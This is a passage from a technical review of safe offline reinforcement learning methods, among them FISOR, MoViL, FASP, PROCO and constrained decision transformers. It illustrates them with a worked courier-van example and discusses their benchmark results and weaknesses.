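Ko and colleagues also show that the weights can be wrong even when the networks can represent the correct ones. In one of their examples, a false solution assigns all the time after the first step to a state that the chosen action reaches with probability 1/4. This violates the flow constraints, but the error cancels out because the only available value function gives that state the same value as the one the action usually reaches. The resulting policy earns 5/8 of the optimal reward. Ozdaglar and colleagues bound this kind of loss by the size of the flow violation,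 and constrain the violation directly instead of penalising large ratios.

Ko and colleagues' method, PDOCRL, avoids a separate extraction step by training the policy together with the weights. It keeps two copies of the occupancy measure, one for estimating reward and cost from the log and one written in terms of an explicit policy. On eight simulated robot tasks, its average cost was 0.30 times the limit, compared with 1.96 for a version with a separate extraction step. PDOCRL stayed within the limit on every task, but its average normalised reward was only 0.30, while imitating the safe episodes earned 0.52 at a cost of 0.82 times the limit. On the two tasks with a four-legged robot, PDOCRL had no violations but earned only 0.03 and 0.00, so some of its safety may come from doing very little.

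## States from which no violation need ever occur

The methods described so far limit average cost, so a policy can meet the limit and still crash occasionally. Another family of methods estimates the feasible region, then tries to keep the policy inside it.

### The best achievable worst case

The idea comes from control theory, where engineers call it *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. It starts from the function h, which is positive where a state violates the constraint. The value of a state s is

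V(s) = min over policies of [max over times t of h(sₜ)], starting from s₀ = s

The maximum gives the constraint value at the worst moment of a trajectory under one policy, and the minimum selects the policy whose worst moment is least bad. If V(s) ≤ 0, some policy starting from s never violates the constraint, and s is called *feasible*; otherwise, every policy eventually violates it.

For example, a van slides down an icy lane towards a wall, one position per step. It cannot stop, but three steps from the wall it can turn into a side road and stay there safely. Let h be 1 at the wall and −1 everywhere else. Two steps from the wall, h is still −1, but the van can no longer avoid a crash, so the value is 1.

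A learner can compute these values with a backup that resembles the one for cost:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V(s′)}, with V(s′) = min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

With γ = 0.9, the value one step from the wall is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. Two steps away it is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62. At the turning, driving on has a value of 0.46 and turning off has a value of −1, so the minimum over the two actions is −1.

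| Steps to the wall | h | Value, no discount | Value, γ = 0.9 | Lowest expected cost, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 (turning) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0 (wall) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The discount makes the backup converge. Without it, the side road's value would have to satisfy V = max{−1, V}, which holds for any V ≥ −1, so an initial guess of 5 would never be corrected. With γ = 0.9, the guess converges to −1 under repeated backups.

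The last column assigns a cost of 1 to the crash and separates the same states. A cost limit, however, can allow a policy to leave the feasible region. Suppose the firm earns 3 if the van drives past the turning to a last customer and 1 if it turns off. Under a limit of 0.1 expected crashes, the best policy drives on in one run out of ten and crashes each time it does, whereas a policy that must stay in the feasible region always turns off.

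Setting the cost limit to zero would also rule out those crashes, but this is hard to do with a learned critic. The correct cost at the turning is 0, the lowest possible value, so an estimate of 0.05 is enough to mark the turning as unsafe. The reachability value there is −1, so an error would have to exceed 1 to make the turning look unsafe.

### Learning the region from logged actions

FISOR, the method of Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, estimates this value from a fixed log. To avoid the underestimated hazards of unlogged actions, FISOR replaces the minimum over next actions with a regression over logged actions only. It fits V(s) to the logged Q values with the loss

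|τ − 1[u > 0]| u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

With τ = 0.9, Q values below V get nine times the weight of those above it, which pulls V towards the Q values of the safest logged actions. The result is a weighted average called an expectile, which stays above the minimum and depends on how many drivers chose the safe action.

The size of h at a violation affects the fitted value at the turning. The benchmark datasets record only whether a step had a cost, so Zheng and colleagues set h to −1 for safe states and 25 for unsafe ones. They chose 25 because it kept the average predicted value near 0, which they could check without running a policy. With their discount of 0.99, driving on past the turning has a value of 24.2, and the fitted value at the turning is at most 0 only if at least 73% of the logged vans turned off. If h were 1 at the wall, 9.5% would be enough.

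If only half the vans turned off, the fitted value at the turning would be 1.5. The backup would pass this value upstream and label the last 92 positions before the turning infeasible as well. This error is conservative, and Zheng and colleagues accept a feasible region that is too small. But it lowers the policy's reward, because FISOR ignores reward in states that it labels infeasible.

### Two objectives and one set of weights

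In feasible states, FISOR maximises reward using only actions with Q ≤ 0, which keep the van in the feasible region. In infeasible states it minimises the worst future violation. Both objectives also keep the policy close to the logged behaviour. The solution multiplies the logged probability of each action by a weight:

w = exp(3Aᵣ) if V ≤ 0 and Q ≤ 0; w = 0 if V ≤ 0 and Q > 0; w = exp(−5Aₕ) if V > 0

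Aᵣ is the *advantage* of an action, the total reward it leads to minus the state's value, and Aₕ is the corresponding quantity for hazard. FISOR learns both before training the policy, so the policy's errors can't feed back into the critics.

Zheng and colleagues argue that choosing the safe action with the highest advantage in each state also maximises total reward. This is true without a constraint, but the advantages are calculated as if unsafe actions will be allowed later. Suppose a van must choose between two safe roads. One earns 5, and the other leads to a yard where the van can earn 10 through an action that is certain to cause a crash, or 0 otherwise. The reward critic assigns the second road a value of 10, so FISOR chooses it, but the hazard rule then forbids the crash and the van earns 0.

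The policy is a diffusion model, and its training multiplies the error on each logged action by w. Zheng and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the trained policy samples from exactly the weighted distribution. When the policy runs, it generates 16 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest hazard estimate.

### What FISOR achieved

The tests covered 26 tasks: nine with robots in the Safety-Gymnasium simulator, eight with balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots in Bullet-Safety-Gym, and nine driving tasks in MetaDrive. The cost limit was 10 per episode in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 in the other two. Zheng and colleagues used the same settings for every task and averaged the results over 20 episodes and three training runs.

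| Task group | FISOR reward | FISOR cost | Behaviour cloning reward | Behaviour cloning cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 6.05 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 10.58 |
| MetaDrive | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 3.21 |

FISOR was the only one of seven methods to stay within the cost limit on all 26 tasks, and on seven of them it was the only method to do so. It earned the highest reward among the safe methods on 20 tasks. Some of those rewards were very low, such as −0.04 for the swimming robot and −0.02 for a car that has to reach buttons, where 0 is the reward of the worst logged episode.

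The method aims for zero violations, but its average cost was zero on only seven tasks. On the harder of two box-pushing tasks, its average cost was 0.89 times the limit, or about nine units per episode. Zheng and colleagues say this is likely because the log constrains the policy only in the states it covers, and the learned values are only approximately optimal even there.

In ablation tests, defining the region with a cost critic instead of the reachability value lowered reward on all eight Bullet tasks and pushed cost over the limit on two. On six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, a version with no objective in infeasible states exceeded the limit on five, with costs of up to 6.5 times the limit. Without that objective, the policy does not learn how to return to the region after leaving it. Replacing the diffusion model with a normal distribution also pushed cost over the limit on five of the six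 tasks.

### Labels that give no distance to danger

If h measured distance, such as a safety margin minus the gap to the nearest obstacle, V would measure how close the best policy has to come to a violation. With labels of −1 and 25, every state from which the van can avoid the wall has an exact value of −1, whether the van is at the turning or a mile away.

FOCAL, the method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, uses the same labels and tries to recover some sense of distance from them. Its policy is a conditional variational autoencoder, which turns a random code into an action in one pass. At run time, the policy multiplies the spread of the random codes by −V, clipped between a small minimum and 1, so states with V near 0 get more typical actions.

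With exact values, the spread would be widest at the turning, where one wrong action is fatal. In practice, the fitted value there is higher than −1 if some logged vans drove on, so FOCAL acts more conservatively, and this depends as much on the mix of logged drivers as on the distance to the wall.

FOCAL also replaces FISOR's exponential weights, which magnify errors. If the critic underestimates an action's hazard by 0.5, FISOR's weight for that action in an infeasible state rises by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12. FISOR limits this by capping its weights, but then all actions at the cap get the same weight. FOCAL changes the reconstructed action directly, in the direction that raises estimated reward in feasible states and lowers estimated hazard in infeasible ones, with a penalty for moving away from the logged action. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation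 and Latent Feasibility Guidance* proves that the variance of this update grows linearly with the variance of the critic's error, whereas with exponential weights it grows exponentially. The paper also reports that FOCAL met the limit on every task tested.

### How far ahead the value reaches

Discounting creates a different problem on long tasks. If a crash is certain in k steps, h is −1 until then and M at the crash, the discounted value is

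V = γᵏ(M + 1) − 1

With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, this falls below 0 at k = 69, so a van 69 steps from an unavoidable crash counts as feasible. With FISOR's M of 25, this mislabeling starts only at 325 steps from the crash, but the region is smaller, as described above. Values near 0 are also the easiest to get wrong, since a small error can change the label.

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids the discount by learning a sequence of sets. The first set K₀ contains every state that is safe now. Each later set keeps the states from which some action leads with certainty to the previous set:

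Kₖ₊₁ = {s in Kₖ : some action leads from s into Kₖ}

In the lane, K₀ contains everything except the wall. K₁ also excludes the position one step from the wall, and K₂ also excludes the position two steps away. The later sets are the same as K₂ because a van at the turning can always turn off. The paper proves that, under mild continuity conditions, the sets shrink to exactly the feasible region.

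The learned version, MoViL, trains one classifier per set. A logged transition is a positive example if it had no violation and ended in the previous set, and a negative example otherwise. The targets are always 0 or 1, so they don't fade as the horizon grows. A state stays in the set if its estimated share of positive examples is above a threshold.

MoViL can remove a wrongly kept state from a later set, but it can never restore a wrongly removed one, and it may then wrongly remove the states that lead to that one as well. It therefore keeps a logged state in set k whenever the next k steps in the log were safe, whatever the classifier outputs.

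*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that every learned set lies inside the corresponding true set if transitions are deterministic and the classifiers are accurate enough. The theorem guarantees that the learned sets also keep the turning only if the share of logged vans that turned off exceeds the sum of the classifier's worst overestimate and worst underestimate. If each error is 0.02, a share of 5% allows a threshold between 0.02 and 0.03, but no threshold works with a share of 3%. FISOR's settings require a much larger share, 73%.

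At deployment, a cloned policy proposes an action and two further classifiers check it. The lower of their two scores determines whether it passes. If the action fails, a fallback based on cost picks another candidate. MoViL met the average cost limit on all 17 Bullet and MetaDrive tasks and had the lowest average cost of the methods compared.

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) presents FASP, which checks for violations only a fixed number of steps ahead. It scores each logged step by the highest discounted cost in the following steps of the same episode. With a discount of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, it labels a step unsafe if a violation follows within 13 steps.

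This score is based on what the driver did, so it can differ from feasibility, which depends on what a driver could have done. A logged van that was ten steps from the wall and later crashed has a score of 0.60, and FASP labels the step unsafe even though the van could still have turned off. Another van that turned off from the same position has a score of 0. Tao and colleagues also give a Bellman equation for the score, but it uses the worst next action, while the feasible region depends on the best one.

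FASP then combines the labels with pessimistic estimates. An autoencoder generates new state-action pairs, and FASP keeps those that a classifier marks as unsafe or that look unlike the logged data. It raises their estimated cost, as constraints penalized Q-learning does for unfamiliar actions, and lowers their estimated reward. The proposed ceiling for that reward appears to be miscalculated, because the derivation treats it as a reward per step but the training objective applies it to the total future reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.99 and a violation 14 steps away, the formula gives −0.15, while a ceiling on the total would have to be about −15.

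FASP stayed within the cost limit on all nine test tasks, with an average reward of 0.72 at a cost of 0.08 times the limit. In the same comparison, FISOR averaged a reward of 0.48 at a cost of 0.25 times the limit, and it exceeded the limit on the running four-legged robot, where Zheng and colleagues had measured almost no cost. Neither paper explains the difference.

The horizon had a large effect. On the four-legged robot with a speed limit, looking one step ahead gave a reward of 1.21 and a cost of 2.66 times the cost limit. Looking 14 steps ahead gave a reward of 0.83 and a cost of 0.07 times the cost limit, and the longest horizon gave no reward and no cost. Tao and colleagues compared these horizons by running the policies.

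### Allowing some cost

Many operators can tolerate some cost, such as fuel or wear, so a region defined by zero violations is too strict. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) defines a feasible region for any budget δ. A state is in the region if the lowest expected cost achievable from it is at most δ, and an action is admissible if the lowest expected cost after taking it is at most δ. The state includes the remaining budget, so the policy can act more cautiously as the budget runs out. The region depends only on a cost critic, so the method needs no Lagrange multiplier, and one trained policy works for every cost limit.

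When transitions are deterministic, the van can subtract each cost from its budget and divide the result by γ to account for discounting. Brahmanage and Kumar point out that this fails when outcomes are random. In the earlier example, one van in twenty has to divert through a district whose safest road has an incident rate of 0.3. A van that arrives there with a budget of 0.1 has no admissible action. If the other vans each use their full 0.1, the average is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.11, which is over the limit.

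They track a different quantity in random problems. One that works here, if the cost values are exact, is the lowest achievable cost from the new state plus the leftover allowance. The diversion uses 0.015 of the 0.1 on average, leaving 0.085. Diverted vans then get a budget of 0.385 and the others get 0.085, for an average of exactly 0.1.

Like constraints penalized Q-learning, the method checks each action separately, so it rules out the courier firm's best mix. The firm would send every van by A or, if it trusted the log, by C. Brahmanage and Kumar tested the method on grid worlds, the standard benchmarks and ship navigation in the Singapore Strait, the last using records of past voyages. They report that it matched or beat existing methods while remaining safe.

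### Random outcomes

Randomness also changes what a zero-violation region means. Under the strict definition, which requires certainty, the courier firm's depot is infeasible.

FISOR's regression averages over outcomes, so it doesn't apply the strict definition. A one-step trip with incident rate p has a hazard value of 26 × 0.99 × p − 1, which is below 0, and therefore counts as feasible, when p is less than about 3.9%. This threshold depends on setting h to 25 after an incident. If h were 1 instead, routes with an incident rate of 50% would qualify. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that disturbances and probabilistic constraints are difficult for their method.

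On the courier's log, the hazard values are −0.74 for route A, 4.1 for route B and −1 for route C, whose five logged trips were all clean. The depot therefore counts as feasible and B is forbidden. C has a higher reward than A, so it gets about 98% of the weighted policy even though FISOR caps the weight. Picking the least hazardous of 16 candidates removes A's remaining share, so every van takes C and the true incident rate is 0.4. Learning only from logged actions doesn't prevent this, because route C is in the log.

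MoViL's action classifiers would estimate the chance of a safe trip as 0.99 for A, 0.80 for B and 1.00 for C, so C would pass any check that A passes. MoViL's proposals come from a policy that imitates high-reward, low-cost episodes, and the best such episodes in this log are the five trips by C.

### Logs with no violations

If a supervisor stops each van one step before the wall, the log contains no state with h above 0, so every state gets a value of −1 and looks feasible.

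PROCO, the method in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, uses a language model to turn a written description of the constraint into a cost function that is deliberately too strict, so it also flags states near a violation. PROCO then checks the function against the data. The function must flag every transition in a small set of unsafe examples, if such a set is available, and the share of safe data it flags must fall within a chosen range. If the function fails either check, the language model gets the results and tries again.

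PROCO also trains several dynamics models and uses them to simulate short trajectories from logged states, with noise added to the actions. It keeps only the trajectories that reach a flagged state. For these, the hazard backup uses the worst next state that any of the models predicts.

The strict cost function matters because simulation errors add up. If it flags the position one step from the wall in the lane, the learner can find that the position two steps away is infeasible from a transition already in the log, without simulation. The paper's theorem gives a lower bound on the hazard value of a doomed state, and the bound falls as the number of steps to the flagged state grows. With h = ±1, γ = 0.99 and a model error that takes 0.05 off the bound per step, the theorem can show that a state is infeasible up to 16 steps before an inevitable violation, but not 17 steps before. If the function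 is too strict and flags the turning, however, the whole lane becomes infeasible.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* reports that adding PROCO to several existing algorithms reduced violations on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with only safe data or very few violations. The result depends on a correct description of what is unsafe and on a state that includes the things described. For example, a cost function can't flag ice on the road if the log doesn't record temperature or grip.

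### Checking a learned region

Few of these papers compare a learned region with the true one. Zheng and colleagues do so on a small task in which a vehicle steers round two hazards. They could find the true region by simulating the most cautious manoeuvre from each state. The reachability value recovered it well from 100,000 transitions, while a cost critic marked far too much of the space as infeasible. MoViL's tests include a similar comparison on a simple steered car, using a region computed by a separate solver. On the benchmark tasks, researchers measure the policy's cost, which doesn't show whether a violation came from a wrong boundary, a poor policy or a starting state that made it unavoidable.

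A firm can use its log to find states that the learner wrongly labels infeasible, but not states that it wrongly labels feasible. If a logged van drove on safely for hundreds of steps from a state labelled infeasible, the label is probably wrong. But if a van crashed after leaving a state labelled feasible, the label may still be right, because the driver may have missed a turn that would have avoided the crash. To show that a state is infeasible, the firm would have to show that every possible action from it ends in a violation, including actions that nobody has logged.

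## Policies conditioned on a target return and a target cost

FISOR and similar methods need accurate critics to separate safe states from unsafe ones. Another family of methods starts without critics and trains a policy to imitate logged actions, using each episode's total reward and cost to decide which actions to imitate and when.

### Copying the safe episodes

The simplest method of this kind is *BC-Safe*, which deletes every episode that exceeded the cost limit and applies behaviour cloning to the rest. It is a strong baseline because it has no critic that could extrapolate beyond the data. In the experiments in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, it stayed within the limit on 37 of 38 simulated tasks.

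If the courier firm deletes the 47 trips that had an incident, 953 trips remain, of which 83% went by A, 16% by B and 0.5% by C. A policy cloned from these trips is almost the same as the log, with a true rate of 0.043 incidents per trip. In the hurried driver's log, 80% of trips went by B and 20% by A. B still makes up 76% of the trips after the deletion, so the clone averages 0.155 incidents per trip, compared with 0.162 before. That exceeds the limit by more than half, even though every trip the clone imitates was free of incidents. Certifying the selected episodes as safe, as Haroon and Fleming do, would therefore not reveal the problem.

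A cloned policy can also fail to match the cost of the episodes it copies even when luck plays little part. On five simulated robot tasks, Liu and colleagues cloned only episodes whose cost was close to a limit of 10. The cloned policies' costs ranged from zero on one task to 3.57 times the limit on another.

BC-Safe cannot combine good parts of different episodes either. Suppose each delivery has two legs. A bold driver earns 3 on the first leg safely, then 3 on the second by taking a shortcut that always causes an incident. A careful driver earns 1 and then 2, with no incidents. The best safe delivery uses the bold driver's first leg and the careful driver's second, and earns 5. BC-Safe deletes all of the bold driver's trips, so its policy earns 3.

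Changing the limit also requires selecting episodes and training again. The training data for a limit of 10 leaves out the additional episodes that a limit of 40 would allow.

### The Constrained Decision Transformer

Liu and colleagues' Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) keeps the unsafe episodes and gives the policy the outcome of each episode as an input. It extends the Decision Transformer, which handles reward only. A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, and most language models use one. In CDT, each step of an episode contributes four items to the sequence:

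- the *return-to-go*, which is the total reward from this step to the end of the episode
- the *cost-to-go*, which is the total cost over the same steps
- the state
- the action

The network reads the last ten steps and outputs a normal distribution over the next action. Training raises the probability of the logged action and adds a small entropy bonus to keep the distribution from becoming too narrow. Training uses no Bellman backups, so errors can't spread from one estimate to another.

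During training, both totals come from the log because the episodes have already ended. During deployment, the operator sets the initial targets, for example a return of 80 and a cost of 10, and the system subtracts each step's reward and cost. If the first step earns 2 and causes one violation, the next targets are 78 and 9. To change the limit, the operator changes the initial cost target and uses the same network.

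Subtracting each cost from the target requires a cost signal that arrives immediately. An incident that the firm learns about from an insurance claim months later could not update the target. The subtraction, as Liu and colleagues print it, can also make the target negative. If the cost target is 0 and a violation occurs, the next target is −1, which no logged episode contains, so the policy has to extrapolate its response.

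Some pairs of targets are impossible. If the best logged episode with a cost of at most 10 earned 70, asking for a return of 90 at a cost of 10 may produce a policy that pursues the reward and breaks the limit. Liu and colleagues therefore add relabelled episodes to the data. They draw an impossible pair at random, find the highest-reward episode within that cost, and copy it with the impossible pair as its label. For targets of 90 and 10, if that episode earned 70 at a cost of 8, each return-to-go in the copy rises by 20 and each cost-to-go by 2, while the states and actions stay the same. The network learns to imitate the best safe episode when the requested return is too high.

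CDT and BC-Safe were the only methods to meet the cost limit on all five tasks. CDT's average normalised reward was 0.83, compared with 0.71 for BC-Safe. Without relabelled episodes, CDT exceeded the limit on every task, by 35% to 89%. A Decision Transformer with only a cost-to-go input added did worse, with costs of 1.3 to 11.8 times the limit.

Liu and colleagues also varied the cost target after training. The actual cost rose with the target and stayed below it, then levelled off once the target exceeded the highest cost in the data. The data suited this test because they had collected it by training an online learner while gradually raising its cost limit, then thinned it to cover the range of costs and rewards evenly.

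### Why asking for a low cost does not cause one

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write down what such a policy learns with unlimited data and a flexible enough network. For a target F, the probability of action a in state s is

π(a | s, F) = π_β(a | s) × P(F | s, a) / P(F | s)

where π_β is the behaviour policy and P(F | s, a) is the share of logged episodes that met the target after taking a in s. The policy therefore favours actions that often preceded the desired outcome in the log. An outcome that depended on luck counts in the same way as one that the action caused.

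The table applies the formula to the courier firm's log.

| Target reward | Target cost | Logged trips that match | Route chosen | True incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 792 | A | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0 | 156 | B | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 39 | B | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | C | 0.40 |

The cost target has no effect because each route has its own reward, so the reward target alone determines the route. The firm gets route B whether it sets the cost target to one incident or to none. If it conditioned only on a cost of 0, it would get the same policy as BC-Safe. Setting the cost target to its actual limit of 0.1 wouldn't help, because the limit applies to an average over many trips and no single trip can cost 0.1.

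Relabelling makes the problem worse here. For every cost target, the highest-reward trip went by C, so every relabelled episode is a trip by C, and the policy chooses C for a firm that sets its target return too high.

Liu and colleagues suggest two defences against lucky episodes. One pairs an impossible target with an episode sampled from near the best safe one, instead of always using the best. The other divides episodes into cells by reward and cost and deletes the cells with few episodes. If the courier firm deleted cells with fewer than ten trips, it would lose the five trips by C, along with the eight incidents on A. Filtering removes lucky episodes only when they are rare, so excessive targets would then lead to B, which had 156 clean trips and is twice as dangerous as the limit allows.

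Liu and colleagues tested CDT by assigning false low costs to up to 2% of the high-cost episodes in one drone dataset. CDT stayed within the limit with the first defence. With the second, its cost reached 1.32 times the limit when 2% were mislabelled. They give no results for CDT without either defence, so it's unclear how much the defences helped.

When outcomes are nearly deterministic, conditioning on a target works better. Bai and colleagues prove that the gap between target and result is at most a constant times

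ε(1/α + 2)H²

where ε is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual outcome, α is the smallest share of logged episodes that match the target exactly from any starting state, and H is the number of steps. For a target that 10% of the episodes match, with 200 steps and ε = 0.001, the bound is 480 even if the constant is only 1. With a cost of at most 1 per step, no episode can cost more than 200. As printed, the cost part of the theorem limits only how far the cost falls *below* the target. The argument appears to work in the other direction too, which is the one that matters for safety.

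The simulated robots fit this assumption much better than the courier's routes do, which helps to explain a result about ε-reducible datasets. Here ε is the earlier measure of whether a log's most rewarding episodes are also safe, not the ε in the theorem. All five of Liu and colleagues' datasets had a negative ε. On two tasks, the researchers raised ε above zero by deleting the high-reward episodes that exceeded the cost limit. The average cost of a Decision Transformer trained without cost information then fell from 3.58 times the limit to 0.97 times, and its reward hardly changed. Deletion worked because an episode's cost on these tasks depended mostly on how the robot moved.

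### Adding value estimates

A cost critic can account for some of the luck that conditioning misses. It averages over all 195 trips by B, including the 39 with incidents, and estimates a cost of 0.20. It can also stitch together parts of different trips. In the two-leg delivery, every fast first leg in the log has a cost-to-go of 1 because the bold driver always crashed later. A critic evaluates the first leg using what the new policy would do next. If the new policy would drive the second leg as the careful driver did, the backup gives the fast first leg a reward of 5 and a cost of 0.

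QPT, the method in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adds a reward critic and a cost critic to a transformer like CDT's. Its training loss is

(imitation error) − α₁ × (estimated reward) + α₂ × (estimated cost)

The imitation term keeps the policy near the logged actions. The weights α₁ and α₂ correct for each critic's scale so that the same settings have roughly the same effect on different datasets.

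QPT also uses the critics at deployment. It runs the transformer with many pairs of reward and cost targets at once to produce a set of candidate actions. It rejects any candidate whose estimated cost exceeds the cost-to-go in its pair, then takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. The operator therefore doesn't have to find a workable reward target by trial and error.

For the courier firm, with a cost target of 0.1, this rule would reject B and accept A. It would also accept C, whose estimated cost is zero, and choose it for its higher reward. QPT adds no safety margin when data are scarce. Its cost backup even uses the lower of two critics' estimates, which Xu and colleagues avoided because it understates cost.

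QPT nevertheless stayed within a cost limit of 10 on all 38 tasks, while CDT did so on 23. QPT earned an average of 0.71 on nine simulated driving tasks, about twice BC-Safe's 0.36, but BC-Safe earned more than QPT on three of the four tasks in which a robot must reach buttons.

The experiment favours every method, because each one's reported figures come from the configuration with the highest measured reward among those within the cost limit. Many of QPT's costs are also close to the limit, including 0.99 on one button task.

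In tests on a hopping robot, the transformer with relabelled data but no critics earned a reward of 0.54 at a cost of 0.65 times the limit. Adding the reward critic raised the reward to 0.85 and the cost to 0.99. Adding only the cost critic cut the cost to 0.22 but also cut the reward to 0.15. With both critics in training and at deployment, QPT earned a reward of 0.88 at a cost of 0.45.

Bai and colleagues' method, RCDT, makes three changes to CDT. It adds a reward critic to the loss and a cost critic whose weight λ rises when the estimated cost is above a reference level and falls when it is below. It also weights each logged episode by

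W = exp(αR) × sigmoid(γ(c_lim − C))

where R and C are the episode's total reward and cost, c_lim is a reference cost, and α and γ set how strongly reward and cost count. The sigmoid is a smooth step that falls from 1 to 0 as the cost passes c_lim. Unlike BC-Safe's deletion, this keeps a little of the information in episodes slightly over the limit.

The weights still favor lucky outcomes. If the courier firm set α to 1 and used a sharp cut-off between 0 and 1 incidents, C's share of the weighted log would rise from 0.5% to about 5%.

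The reference level for λ stays fixed during training, but the operator may later choose a different limit, and Bai and colleagues rely on the cost-to-go input to adjust the policy to it. They tested one trained policy per dataset under three limits and averaged the results. RCDT's average cost exceeded the limit on five of 34 tasks, compared with 11 for CDT. On four of the six tasks where only RCDT met the limit, its average cost was around 0.98 to 0.99 times the limit, so the policy may have exceeded the strictest of the three limits there. The 34 tasks also exclude the four button tasks, on which CDT's costs were 4.9 to 7.2 times the limit in QPT's experiments.

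It is less clear which of RCDT's changes made it safer. Bai and colleagues removed the changes one at a time on three tasks, but CDT was already well within the cost limit on all three, so the cost penalty lowered the cost of policies that were already safe.

Removing the 40% of episodes with the highest reward from the log lowered RCDT's reward on the hopping robot from 0.80 to 0.46 and raised its cost from 0.45 to 0.74 times the limit. CDT's reward fell from 0.61 to 0.27.

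### Changing what the policy imitates

Three other methods also use imitation but change what the policy learns from. *Trajectory classification* (TraC), which Gong, Kumar and Varakantham proposed in 2025, sorts logged episodes into desirable and undesirable sets according to their total reward and cost. It trains the policy to imitate the first set and avoid the second, so it also learns from the unsafe episodes that BC-Safe discards. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, TraC exceeded the cost limit on four of the 34 tasks, one fewer than RCDT. Its average rewards were lower than RCDT's, for example 0.53 against 0.69 on the driving tasks, and it needed a separate policy for each limit.

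The courier's log would give TraC evidence against B, because 39 of B's trips belong in the undesirable set, but no evidence against C.

OASIS trains a diffusion model to generate episodes with a chosen reward and cost, then trains an ordinary offline learner with a Lagrange multiplier on those episodes. Trained on the courier's log, the diffusion model could generate a new dataset of clean trips by C. In QPT's experiments, OASIS met the limit on four of eight Bullet tasks, with an average cost of 1.16 times the limit. On the driving tasks it was safe, but its reward was −0.02, lower than that of the worst logged episode.

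*Latent safety-constrained policy learning* (LSPC) restricts the actions available to the policy. It trains a conditional variational autoencoder, a type of network that constraints penalized Q-learning also uses, as a detector, and searches for reward only within a region of its code space. Bai and colleagues describe this region as encoding both reward and cost. The decoder has learned from logged actions, so codes from this region should produce similar ones. This protects against actions missing from the log but not against route C.

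### Serving a limit chosen at deployment

A firm may need a stricter cost limit in winter, or a different one for each customer. CDT handles these changes through its cost target, and other methods use critics or planning.

*Constraint-adaptive policy switching* (CAPS; Chemingui et al., 2025) trains several policies with different balances between reward and cost. At each step, it picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost fits the remaining budget. With one policy for A and one for B, the courier firm would use A at a limit of 0.1 and B at 0.2, without retraining. At 0.15 it would still use A every day and earn 1, although a mix of A and B could earn about 2.5. CAPS exceeded a limit of 10 on 13 of the 38 tasks in QPT's experiments, which suggests that its cost estimates are often too low.

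The *constraint-conditioned actor-critic* (CCAC) gives the cost limit to the policy and the critics as an extra input, so one set of networks covers a continuous range of limits. The critics still have to estimate the policy's cost at each limit, and limits far from the costs in the dataset require extrapolation.

TREBI, a 2023 method for budgets that can change in real time, uses a diffusion model to generate whole trajectories that fit the budget. FISOR's diffusion model generates only the next action. Planning further ahead lets the policy save some of its budget for a difficult stretch, provided that it reaches the states it predicts.

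A new limit adds no evidence to the log, so even with a budget of 0.01, CAPS or CCAC could still choose route C.

### Several limits at once

A delivery robot may have separate limits on collisions, driving too fast and driving too slowly. CDT can take a cost-to-go for each, but a reward target that is reasonable under one limit may be impossible under another. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) lets the system choose the reward target.

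CORMA trains one network, called an expert, for each constraint. Each expert learns from episodes with a low cost on its own constraint and a relatively high reward, and predicts a normal distribution for the return-to-go. Another network, the router, gives each expert a weight αᵢ based on the state and the remaining budgets, with weights that add up to 1. CORMA multiplies the distributions together, each raised to the power of its weight. The result is a normal distribution with

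mean = Σ(αᵢμᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(αᵢ/σᵢ²)

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation from expert i. CORMA samples the reward target from this distribution and passes it, with all the remaining budgets, to a network that chooses the action.

Suppose the collision expert predicts a return of 80 with a standard deviation of 10, the speed expert predicts 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and the weights are equal. The combined mean is 56, which is closer to the more certain prediction but still above the 50 that the speed expert predicts for a typical episode within its limit. A weighted average can't fall below its smallest component, so the fusion itself does not ensure that the strictest constraint determines the result.

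Ni and colleagues tested CORMA on ten simulated tasks, each with two or three constraints. They measured safety by the highest ratio of cost to limit across the constraints. CORMA met every limit on all ten tasks, with highest ratios between 0.89 and 0.98. CAPS and CCAC each did so on seven tasks, and a version of CDT with several cost targets did so on one. When a single network replaced the experts, CORMA failed on every task, which is good evidence that separate experts help.

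CORMA also replaces the transformer with Mamba, a sequence model whose computing time grows in proportion to the length of its input. A transformer's computing time grows with the square of that length, and each extra constraint lengthens the input by one item per step. CORMA took 0.005 seconds to choose an action, compared with 0.008 for CDT. Mamba also improved safety, since a version with the same experts and a transformer met every limit on only six tasks.

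Ni and colleagues then tested the trained policies on combinations of cost limits absent from training. In a drone-circling task with three constraints, CORMA kept every cost within its limit, even for the combinations furthest from the training data. The baselines' violations grew as the combinations got further from that data.

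## How the methods compare on shared benchmarks

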